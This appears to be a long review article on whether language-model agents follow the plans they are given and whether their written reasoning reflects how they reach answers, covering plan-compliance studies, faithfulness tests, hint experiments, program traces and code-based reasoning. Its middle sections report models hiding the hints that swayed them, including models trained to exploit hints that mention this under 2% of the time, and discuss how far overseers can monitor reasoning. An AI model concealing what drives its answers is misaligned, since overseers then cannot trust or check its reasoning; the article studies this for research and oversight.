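The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if compliance and success were unrelated. Only the first two results are statistically significant, and even these could partly reflect runs that ended early. Such runs cover few phases and fail to fix the bug, but the low compliance may not have caused the failure.

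Task difficulty can distort the comparison in the other direction. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were often on the tasks it was most likely to fail.

### Reminders and less familiar tasks

Repeating a plan should help if the plan loses influence because it is far back in the input. Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan every five steps, and success rose for all four models, including on the subset of tasks with stable results. They report that the reminders kept agents from straying from the task, for example into unrelated folders.

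The compliance of three models barely changed, so reminders apparently helped in ways that the scores do not measure. It is also unclear how much the plan's content mattered. Repeating a sentence such as "keep working on the reported bug" might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. Still, the method adds little overhead. Liu and colleagues also suggest monitoring compliance during a run and sending a reminder only when the agent departs from the plan in a harmful way.

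The researchers also tested the agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to choose code less likely to be in models' training data. Average compliance was 13% lower. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. This drop on less familiar problems fits the view that compliance partly reflects training, but the problems were also harder. The sample was small, since the researchers kept only the 31 of 266 tasks that at least one of the models had solved under the standard plan.

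### Plans that the model writes itself

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were given their own plans instead of an operator's. It tested three newer models on household tasks in a text-based game (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified. Each model first wrote a plan, then started an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its input.

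A rule-based checker compared each plan with the actions that followed. It allowed extra actions, but every step it could check had to occur in the plan's order. One plan was to go to a countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, and the checker did not penalize the agent for this. The table gives the share of runs that preserved the plan's structure.

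| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The range is therefore about 12% to 68%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks. That range omits WebArena and does not cover Gemma's result on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's discussion of WebArena also gives higher figures than its table.

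Models preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 preserved 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, 8.6% of those with eight to ten, and 4.2% of longer ones. Much of this decline is expected, because a plan counts as preserved only if every step matches. If Qwen3.6 followed each step with a constant probability of 77%, the pⁿ formula would give about 19% for six or seven steps and 10% for eight to ten. These figures are therefore not evidence that later steps had less influence than earlier ones. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 preserved 36.5% of plans with four or five steps but only 9.5% of those with six or seven, a steeper drop than the formula predicts. The limit of 24 actions per task may have contributed, because the model was more likely to reach it on longer plans.

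The percentages also depend on a judgement that people find difficult. Two annotators independently read 100 ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on whether the agent had preserved the plan in 71% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35, and the checker's kappas with the two annotators were 0.31 and 0.34. Deciding whether an action belongs to a broad phase such as "patching", as in SWE-agent's trajectories, is apparently much easier than deciding whether a whole run followed a freely worded plan.

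Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with executors, programs that control the order of the work. One followed a fixed list, another revised the remaining steps after each result, and a third divided the task into subgoals for separate workers. The fourth tried several plans from scratch and had a model judge pick the best attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved these shares of tasks:

| Set-up | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
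|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in the input, ordinary loop | 48% | 36% |
| Executor for the type of plan the model chose | 72% | 42% |
| Best single executor for all tasks | 92% | 44% |

The paper's headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, are measured from the second row to the last. The researchers identified the best executor from results on the same tasks, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than an operator could count on. When the model chose the type of plan itself, it got only part of the benefit, and its choices did no better than expected from randomly shuffling them across tasks.

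The best executor on ALFWorld tried several plans per task, about three on average, and restarted the game for each one. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't restart this way. The extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, because three ordinary runs with the same judge solved 12 to 38 percentage points fewer ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model. The executor that used subgoals made one attempt per task and reached 84% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

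Better compliance might explain these gains, but the study did not measure compliance the same way for both kinds of run. For runs with executors, it assumed that the plan's structure was preserved because the code sent out the steps in order. This does not show whether the model carried out each step. With the subgoal executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed every planned step in only 37% of ALFWorld tasks but solved 84%, so it solved at least 47% of the tasks without completing its plan.

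Plans that a model judge rated higher also did not reliably lead to better results. The judge scored the written plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between score and success on ALFWorld was never stronger than 0.18.

### Using a model to judge adherence

Software can label test runs and file edits fairly easily, but many plans contain steps that are harder to label, such as "check whether the sources agree". For these, researchers often give the plan and the trajectory to another language model and ask it for a score. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such judges, each with a single criterion. GPA stands for goal, plan and action.

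The plan adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions correspond to each step of its stated plan, or of the revised plan if the agent changed it. It gives a score from 0 to 3. A separate judge assesses the quality of the plan, so an agent can get full marks for carrying out a useless plan. Each judge's prompt contains a definition of the criterion, a description of the agent and one or two scored examples.

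Jia and colleagues tested the judges, all run on Claude 4 Sonnet, on 59 trajectories from an agent that answers research questions on the web. Human annotators had identified 65 adherence errors, and the adherence judge found 89% of them. Of the errors it flagged, the annotators had classed only 52% as adherence errors. The researchers believe this understates its precision, because the judges also found genuine errors that the annotators had missed.

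The judge's overall scores were closer to human scores. It agreed with a human scorer on 86% of trajectories when the two middle scores were combined, and the correlation on the full scale was 0.92. It was also fairly consistent when it scored the same trajectory five times (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge of plan quality was less consistent, at 0.63, until the researchers refined its prompt.

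These results support using the judge to compare versions of an agent or to select runs for human review. About half its flags are disputed, so it would be a poor basis for stopping an agent automatically. All the evidence on adherence comes from one agent that wrote its plans down. Jia and colleagues did not use the adherence judge on their other two datasets because those agents' plans were not visible in the trajectories. Like the phase scores, the judge measures only whether actions match a plan, not whether the plan caused them.

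### Rewarding adherence in training

Adherence scores can also be used to train models. *PilotRL*, a method by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The model made 16 attempts per task, and each attempt's reward depended on how far it scored above or below the group's average.

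Training had three stages. In the first, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the plans, and the model in training learned to carry them out. DeepSeek-V3 scored each action 2 for full compliance with the current step, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. The reward combined this adherence score with equally weighted scores for correct formatting and for completing the task. The second stage rewarded the model for writing good plans, and the third rewarded it only for correct formatting and the final result.

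The first stage rewards following the plan as much as solving the task. If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, an attempt that follows a bad plan perfectly and fails gets 2 points, the same as one that ignores the plan and solves the task efficiently. This may be a reasonable way to start teaching a skill, since the later stages shift the weight towards results.

Lu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six simple environments, mostly games and household tasks. The full method reached an average score of 69.6. Removing the first stage lowered the score to 66.7, a relative drop of 4.2%, and removing the plan-writing stage instead led to a relative drop of 4.3%. For the model whose progress the researchers plotted, the adherence score rose during the first stage and stayed high after it no longer counted towards the reward.

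DeepSeek-V3 provided the early plans, simulated the environments during training, scored adherence and judged the final results. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could carry over into the trained models. The method also revises the remaining steps of the plan after every action, even when the agent has departed from it. This helps the agent recover from mistakes, but it does not suit an operator who needs the agent to follow a fixed procedure. The tests measured success on the tasks, so they do not show whether a trained model would follow an unusual plan that conflicts with its habits. Changing the plans, as was done with SWE-agent, could test this.

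### When departing from the plan is better

Some departures from the plan are sensible. If a bug report already names the faulty line, GPT-5 mini may lose nothing by skipping reproduction. A planned step can even block progress. Liu and colleagues looked at bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan. Under the standard plan, the agents wrote incorrect reproduction tests and then repeatedly changed the code to try to pass them. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

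Such cases were rare. Depending on the model, agents solved between 11 and 34 tasks without the plan but not with it, and only 4 to 16 of these had failed in all three runs with the plan. Chance could explain some of those 4 to 16. An agent with a 10% chance of fixing a bug will fail three times in a row 73% of the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt with or without the plan. Liu and colleagues also worry that a model may have seen the solution in training if it produces the right patch without investigating the bug.

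It is less clear why Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them, against its instructions. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents putting an effective workflow ahead of a suboptimal order, but a model that follows its training habits regardless of the task would behave the same way. Separating the two explanations would require tasks in which the plan's unusual order is clearly better. An agent that uses judgement should follow the plan in those tasks and override it elsewhere.

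Liu and colleagues recommend that agent designers use compliance as a diagnostic signal rather than maximise it. That makes sense for software repair, where tests can show whether an unplanned route worked, but less so when the steps exist because nobody can check the outcome in time. On the telephone health line, the model can reasonably skip asking for the baby's temperature if the mother has just given it. It should still ask the baby's age even if the call sounds routine, because a wrong guess may never be discovered. Rules about which actions an agent may take need even stricter treatment.

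Operators can reduce the conflict by writing sensible exceptions into the plan. For example, the instruction "Reproduce the bug unless the report includes a failing test" lets the agent save time on easy cases, and a reviewer can check the trajectory to see whether the exception applied.

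## Whether written reasoning steps produce the answer

Whether a model followed a plan is harder to check from its written reasoning than from its actions, because a model can write out every step of a procedure and still reach its answer another way. When it writes the answer, its input contains both the question and the reasoning, and it can draw on either. On the health line, a model that writes out the fever rule may still base its advice only on what the mother said.

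Let Q be the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. Q influences R and can also influence A directly, so R and A can agree even if R has no effect on A. A tester can find out whether R affects A by changing R and keeping Q fixed, as in the change-the-plan test.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) describes several ways in which reasoning can fail to explain an answer. The reasoning may be post hoc, meaning that the answer was settled before the model wrote it. The extra text may give the model room for useful calculations that it doesn't write down. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

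### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Lanham and colleagues tested each possibility on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning samples per question, averaging four sentences each.

The first test cuts each reasoning sample short before the first sentence and after every sentence, and makes the model answer immediately each time. If the answer changes, the missing text mattered. If it stays the same, the model didn't need that text, but may still have used it to confirm an answer it could have reached anyway.

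In the second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. An answer that follows the mistake shows that the model used the text. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it in a later sentence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rules out such corrections by deleting everything after the corrupted step.

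The table shows five of the eight sets. Each score is roughly the share of altered samples that led to a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text.

| Questions | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
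| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model therefore depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues then measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with reasoning than without it. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers for larger models and for easier sums. The researchers suggest choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters. However, a model that can already do a task needs written steps less, so the measure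 may reflect how much a model needs its reasoning more than how accurately the reasoning describes what the model did.

To test whether written reasoning helps by giving a model extra room for hidden calculation, researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise, so extra room alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning in this model. To test whether the wording carried hidden information, they had the model paraphrase the reasoning without access to the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but it would have fallen if the benefit had depended on the exact wording.

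These results may not hold for other systems. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports the same four tests on two audio models, whose answers changed much more often when the reasoning was cut short, corrupted or replaced with dummy text. Lanham and colleagues stress that nobody has an independent record of how a model reached its answer, so each test can only rule out one kind of failure.

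### Deleting one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a finer version of the cutting test to 16 newer models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and, separately, showed the model each sentence alone. A step is "necessary" if the answer changes without it and "sufficient" if it leads to the original answer by itself.

When models classified short reviews as positive or negative, deleting a reasoning step changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and changed the answer of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 88.3% of the time. On 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if its steps are rarely necessary and it does not improve accuracy. They conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning and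 that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains the difference between models.

The data do not support conclusions this strong. For a review containing the words "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to a negative verdict. Deleting any one leaves four that point the same way, so the answer would stay the same even if the model used all five.

The result for o4-mini has a different problem. Given a single step, the model returned its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between two labels would match about half the time. Most likely, the model often returned no readable label, and the same failure could account for much of the 88.3%. Similarly, Kimi-K2.5 classified 0% of reviews correctly when it had to answer directly. A model that guessed would have scored far higher, so this result does not prove, as Basu and Chakraborty claim, that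 the model cannot do the task without reasoning.

The argument about training is also partly circular, because the researchers classed Grok-4 as lacking this kind of training based on how it behaved in their tests. xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode.

### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

A mother who calls the health line might add that her sister, a nurse, thinks the baby is fine. If this remark changes the model's advice, accurate reasoning should mention it. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and, when the answer changes to the hinted option, checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning that doesn't mention it has left out something that affected the answer, though reasoning that does may still be inaccurate in other ways.

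Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to the prompt that favor a particular answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions them, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning justified those answers on other grounds.

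Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

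Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. One cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another claimed the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. Five of the six hints added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Young measured whether the models acknowledged the hints in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, software searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the cases without a match.

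| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

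Scores from the Claude judge ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relation to model size. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached passes a keyword search, while the Claude judge may not count it as relying on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the keyword method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the Claude judge, with 68.3%.

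The rates reported for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely. Chen and colleagues found 39% and Young found 74.8%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, the judging criteria differed, and the hosted model may have changed between studies. A rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will omit an influence in ordinary use, though comparisons between models within a study are more informative.

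Some reasoning that left out the hint may have been accurate, because the model may have switched to the target answer by accident. Young's sixth hint moved the target option to position A and added no text. Models switched to the target in only 186 of 5,976 such runs, and some of these switches may have been accidental. If 186 switches were accidental when the hint was a supposed earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in that row.

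Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, the user may never learn of it. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an operator who wants to know what influenced the advice on a call would have to keep both the reasoning and the reply.

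### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Operators can also arrange the work so that an irrelevant remark has fewer chances to affect the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model split a question into simpler ones. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model asks when each band formed. It answers each sub-question from a fresh copy of the prompt that leaves out the original question and the other sub-questions. The model then receives the original question again, along with the sub-questions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

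On the health line, one sub-question could be whether ten weeks is less than three months. The model would answer it without the nurse's opinion in its input.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reasoning and with an intermediate version, in which the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. They used 1,200 questions from four sets.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
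|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering each sub-question in a separate context made the final answer depend more on the written steps and cut the effect of the user's suggestion by more than half. It also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, leaving the method only about two points better than answering from worked examples without reasoning. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

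Putting the sub-questions in one text made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion, even though inserted mistakes affected its answers more. The suggestion still had some influence when the sub-questions were answered in separate contexts, presumably because the model saw it when choosing the sub-questions and when giving the final answer.

When a model's final answer depends more on its written steps, an error in one sub-answer is more likely to make the final answer wrong. Checking the individual steps therefore becomes more important, but ordinary prose makes them hard to check because it rarely marks where one step ends or which facts the step uses.

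### Reasoning written as a program trace

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, present a format called Program Trace Prompting, in which a model writes its reasoning as if a program had printed it. The prompt contains a short description of each permitted step, with its name, the type of its inputs and the type of its result. For the health line, one description might be:

```python
def extract_facts(call: str) -> tuple[float, float, bool]:
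    """Return age in months, temperature, and whether the baby seems hot."""
```

There is no code under the description. The prompt also contains a few worked examples in which each step appears with its actual inputs and result:

```text
Calling extract_facts('My ten-week-old is 38.4, hot and very sleepy')...
...extract_facts returned (2.3, 38.4, True)
Calling young_baby_rule(2.3, 38.4, True)...
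...young_baby_rule returned 'URGENT_ADVICE'
```

Cohen and Cohen wrote small programs to print the traces for such examples. The programs worked only for the example questions, often by looking up stored results. For a new question, the model writes the whole trace, including the results. The steps are not run as code, so they can involve judgements that are hard to program, such as which sport an athlete plays.

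The trace format did not lower a strong model's average accuracy. On 23 varied reasoning tasks, a Claude Sonnet model averaged 86.4% with traces and 85.5% with ordinary reasoning. With traces, it did significantly worse on two tasks and significantly better on three. Its calls were well formed in 99.3% of cases, and it never invented a step name. Many smaller models did worse with traces.

Because each step lists its inputs, a tester can rerun it alone. The tester gives the model the same descriptions and examples but ends the prompt with a single call, such as `young_baby_rule(2.3, 38.4, True)`. If the step really depends only on its listed inputs, then

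P(result | step, inputs) = P(result | step, inputs, everything earlier in the trace).

Cohen and Cohen call a reasoning step modular if its output depends only on its stated inputs. Suppose a step that applies a rule returns "URGENT_ADVICE" in the trace but "NEXT_RULE" when a tester reruns it alone with the same inputs. The step in the trace may have drawn on something outside those inputs, such as a mother's remark that her baby is very sleepy.

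One experiment shows that a written trace can be misleading about how a model reaches its answer. The task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, for example one in which a footballer scores a touchdown. One step identified the athlete's sport, another identified the sport of the action, and a third compared them. The researchers removed the athlete's sport from the third step's inputs, so the step no longer listed the information needed for the comparison. Accuracy did not fall (97.4% before, 98.4% after), because the model could still find the missing sport elsewhere in the trace. When they reran the step with only its listed input, its result matched the one in the trace just 56.8% of the time.

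They then put the new result into the trace and let the model continue. Accuracy was still 97.4%. The model often reached the right answer by adding a second comparison, this time with the whole trace available. Checking only final answers would have missed the problem, so Cohen and Cohen also compared the number and order of the steps.

Some mismatches, however, reflect mistakes in an unfamiliar format rather than unfaithful reasoning. On 16 kinds of step that ordinary code could check, the model was right 97.5% of the time within a trace and 91.0% of the time when it carried out the step alone. Interrupting a trace and having the model continue it can also change what follows, even if the tester alters nothing, so the researchers included interruptions without alterations as a control.

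After these checks, 2 of 25 steps from language tasks clearly depended on something besides their inputs, and a third may have. Such dependencies were more common in algorithmic tasks. The samples were small, with 30 examples per task in the algorithmic tests, so steps that passed may also have hidden dependencies.

Traces also help locate errors. Of the wrong answers the researchers examined, 78% came from a step that returned a wrong result. In the other 22%, each step looked right on its own, but the model had combined them badly, usually by copying a value from the wrong place.

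### Training a model to write traces that software can audit

A model that learns the format in training doesn't need long prompts full of examples. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate traces written by Claude models, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers in the right format. They trained a second copy of the model in a similar way on ordinary reasoning.

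The main test used medical calculations. The model had to extract values from a patient's notes and apply a formula or a list of scoring rules given in the prompt. The table compares the two trained copies with a version of the same base model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

| Test | Trained on traces | Trained on ordinary reasoning | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
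| Medical formulas | 83.6% | 75.9% | 36.9% |
| Medical rules | 43.2% | 38.4% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 77.0% | 94.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.3% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.9% | 59.1% | 54.7% |

The paper's abstract reports an advantage of nearly ten points on the kinds of task used in training, but over models that had not received the same training. Compared with the copy trained on ordinary reasoning, the model's advantage was 2.7 points on those tasks and less than one point over all ten tests. The trace format therefore did no overall harm at this size, but the model remained far behind specialised reasoning models in mathematics.

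Leng and colleagues then wrote audits, which are short queries that software runs on a trace. One audit counts the scoring rules that the model extracted and checks that the model evaluated each rule once. On the rule-based problems, 14% of traces failed this audit. The answer was correct in 21% of the traces that failed and 47% of those that passed. Another audit found that the model added up the rule scores incorrectly in 20% of traces. Accuracy was 26% for these traces and 48% for the rest.

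On the formula problems, 49% of traces contained a calculation that was not exactly right, but those traces reached correct final answers about as often as the others. The test accepts answers within a tolerance, while the audit required exact equality.

A second kind of audit uses a statistical model, rather than hand-written checks, to learn which sequences of step names are common and flag unusual ones. On the formula problems, the third of traces with the most typical sequences had correct answers 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the least typical third. The method is less reliable for other models. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote traces for the rule-based problems, those with typical sequences were less accurate than those with atypical ones (33% against 47%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

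Passing an audit also doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since more than half of the rule-based answers were wrong even when the model had evaluated every rule. The model may have extracted the wrong value from the notes, an error that counting steps can't detect.

### What a checkable trace is worth

A well-formed trace may play no part in producing the answer. In the sports experiment, the model named a step, listed its input and gave a result that could not have come from that input. Training can make this worse because, as Leng and colleagues point out, rewarding correct answers also reinforces a trace that skips a rule if the answer happens to be right. In Somov and colleagues' experiments with edited checklists, models often failed to follow a structure that they had appeared to use.

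A trace can justify an answer even if it didn't cause it. If the extracted age and temperature match the mother's words and the rule gives urgent advice for those values, the advice is right, however the model arrived at it. A reviewer can check this more easily in a trace than in free prose, and software can do some of the checking. But checking one call doesn't show what the model will do on the next. To predict that, the operator needs to know whether the steps determine the answer, which requires rerunning steps or changing their values, unless code that actually runs makes the decision.

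Ordinary written reasoning can also be useful without being fully faithful. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if an overseer can use it to detect behaviour that matters, such as an intention to break a rule. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that monitorability requires only a correlation between the text and the behaviour. Reasoning that mentions an improper shortcut is a good reason to investigate, but the hint experiments show that not mentioning one is weak evidence that the model didn't take it.

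Meek and colleagues, whose work Young cites, found that monitorability also varied sharply between model families. An operator who relies on reading the reasoning therefore has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

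## Programs that run outside the model

Developers can have a computer run the steps of a program instead of having the model write the result of each step, as in a program trace. Either the model writes a program for each question, or a person writes a single program in advance that calls the model for the steps that need language or judgement.

### When the model writes the program

Two research groups published versions of the first arrangement in November 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, showed models a few problems solved in Python and then asked for a program that would solve a new one. An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, computed the answer. In one of the PAL examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. A program for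 this could be:

```python
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
answer = money - bagels * price
```

The model does no arithmetic. It writes these lines, and the interpreter returns 8.

Most of the early results came from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The table compares programs with ordinary written reasoning by the same model.

| Source | Model | Problems | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
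| Gao and colleagues | Codex | School word problems (GSM8K) | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | The same problems with larger numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | Counting objects of one kind | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 58.2% | 74.0% |
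| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | School word problems (GSM8K) | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 97.0% | 97.4% |

Programs helped most where the numbers were large. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question with small and then large numbers. The written reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the model had usually understood the problem and then miscalculated. Arithmetic errors may not explain the whole advantage of programs, however. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's written reasoning, its GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way in which the calculator's results had to be fitted back into the text.

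### What running the program guarantees

The Python interpreter receives only the program, not the original question. If someone changes a number or an operation in the program, the answer changes as the rules of Python require. This shows that the answer depends on the written steps, at least in the last stage, where the program is run. That dependence is much harder to establish for written reasoning.

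Lyu and colleagues built on this in 2023 with Faithful Chain-of-Thought. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the model translates the question into a chain of steps in a formal language, and a deterministic program works out the answer. That program can be a Python interpreter, an interpreter for logical rules, or a planner that searches for a sequence of actions.

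The program may not express what the question meant. If the model overlooks the word "each" and writes `answer = money - price`, the interpreter returns 20 without an error. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar method for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formulation is wrong, the answer still follows from it but doesn't answer the question.

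A translation can also leave out facts that a human reader takes for granted. The survey gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The software cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes systems that translate a problem several times and take the most common answer. This should help with occasional mistakes, but not when the model leaves out the same fact every time.

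Sometimes the model does the difficult step before the program runs. In one PAL example, the task is to count the vegetables in a list that also contains furniture. The program adds up the quantities of potatoes, onions and other vegetables, but the model has already identified which objects are vegetables.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% of them, the program used the right calculation but the wrong values, for example from the wrong place in a table. In 33% the calculation was wrong, in 15% both the calculation and the values were wrong, and the remaining 5% were in fact correct.

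### When the model solves the problem first

Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than Codex did. GPT-5, for example, could add up more than 2,000 numbers in a single reply in Sinha and colleagues' tests. This weakens the original reason for using programs. It also creates a new problem, because a reasoning model can work out the answer before it writes the program.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied this in three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b. They gave the models problems that involved scheduling meetings, solving logic grids and stacking blocks, and told them to write a program to do the solving rather than do it themselves. Another model labelled 2,000 outputs, and its paragraph labels matched a human's in 103 of 110 cases.

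In 85% of the outputs, the model tried out or ruled out possible answers before it wrote the program. When it reached a full answer this way, that answer was wrong in only 2% to 13% of the cases the researchers could check, depending on the model. Most programs then calculated the answer again from the problem's data. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) reused at least part of the earlier answer. In 47 of these, the program just printed the earlier answer, so the final answer followed from the program only because the model had already written it there.

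When the model's first answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that simply printed that answer could correct it, whereas 32% of the 84 that recalculated got the right result. Another 37 of the 84 repeated the same wrong answer, probably because the model had misunderstood the problem both times, though some may have been copies that the labelling missed. Tests that check only results can't detect copying, since all 26 programs that printed a correct answer passed.

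The experiment did not test the models without a program, so it does not show how much the programs improved accuracy. It also left out the leading commercial models, whose developers release at most a summary of the models' reasoning.

Warnings against solving the problem in advance reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the text devoted to solving by 97% without lowering accuracy. The method needs problems whose values can be separated cleanly from their structure, and they tried it only on the two scheduling tasks. It also made Qwen's reasoning 54% longer, partly because the model had to allow for values it wasn't given.

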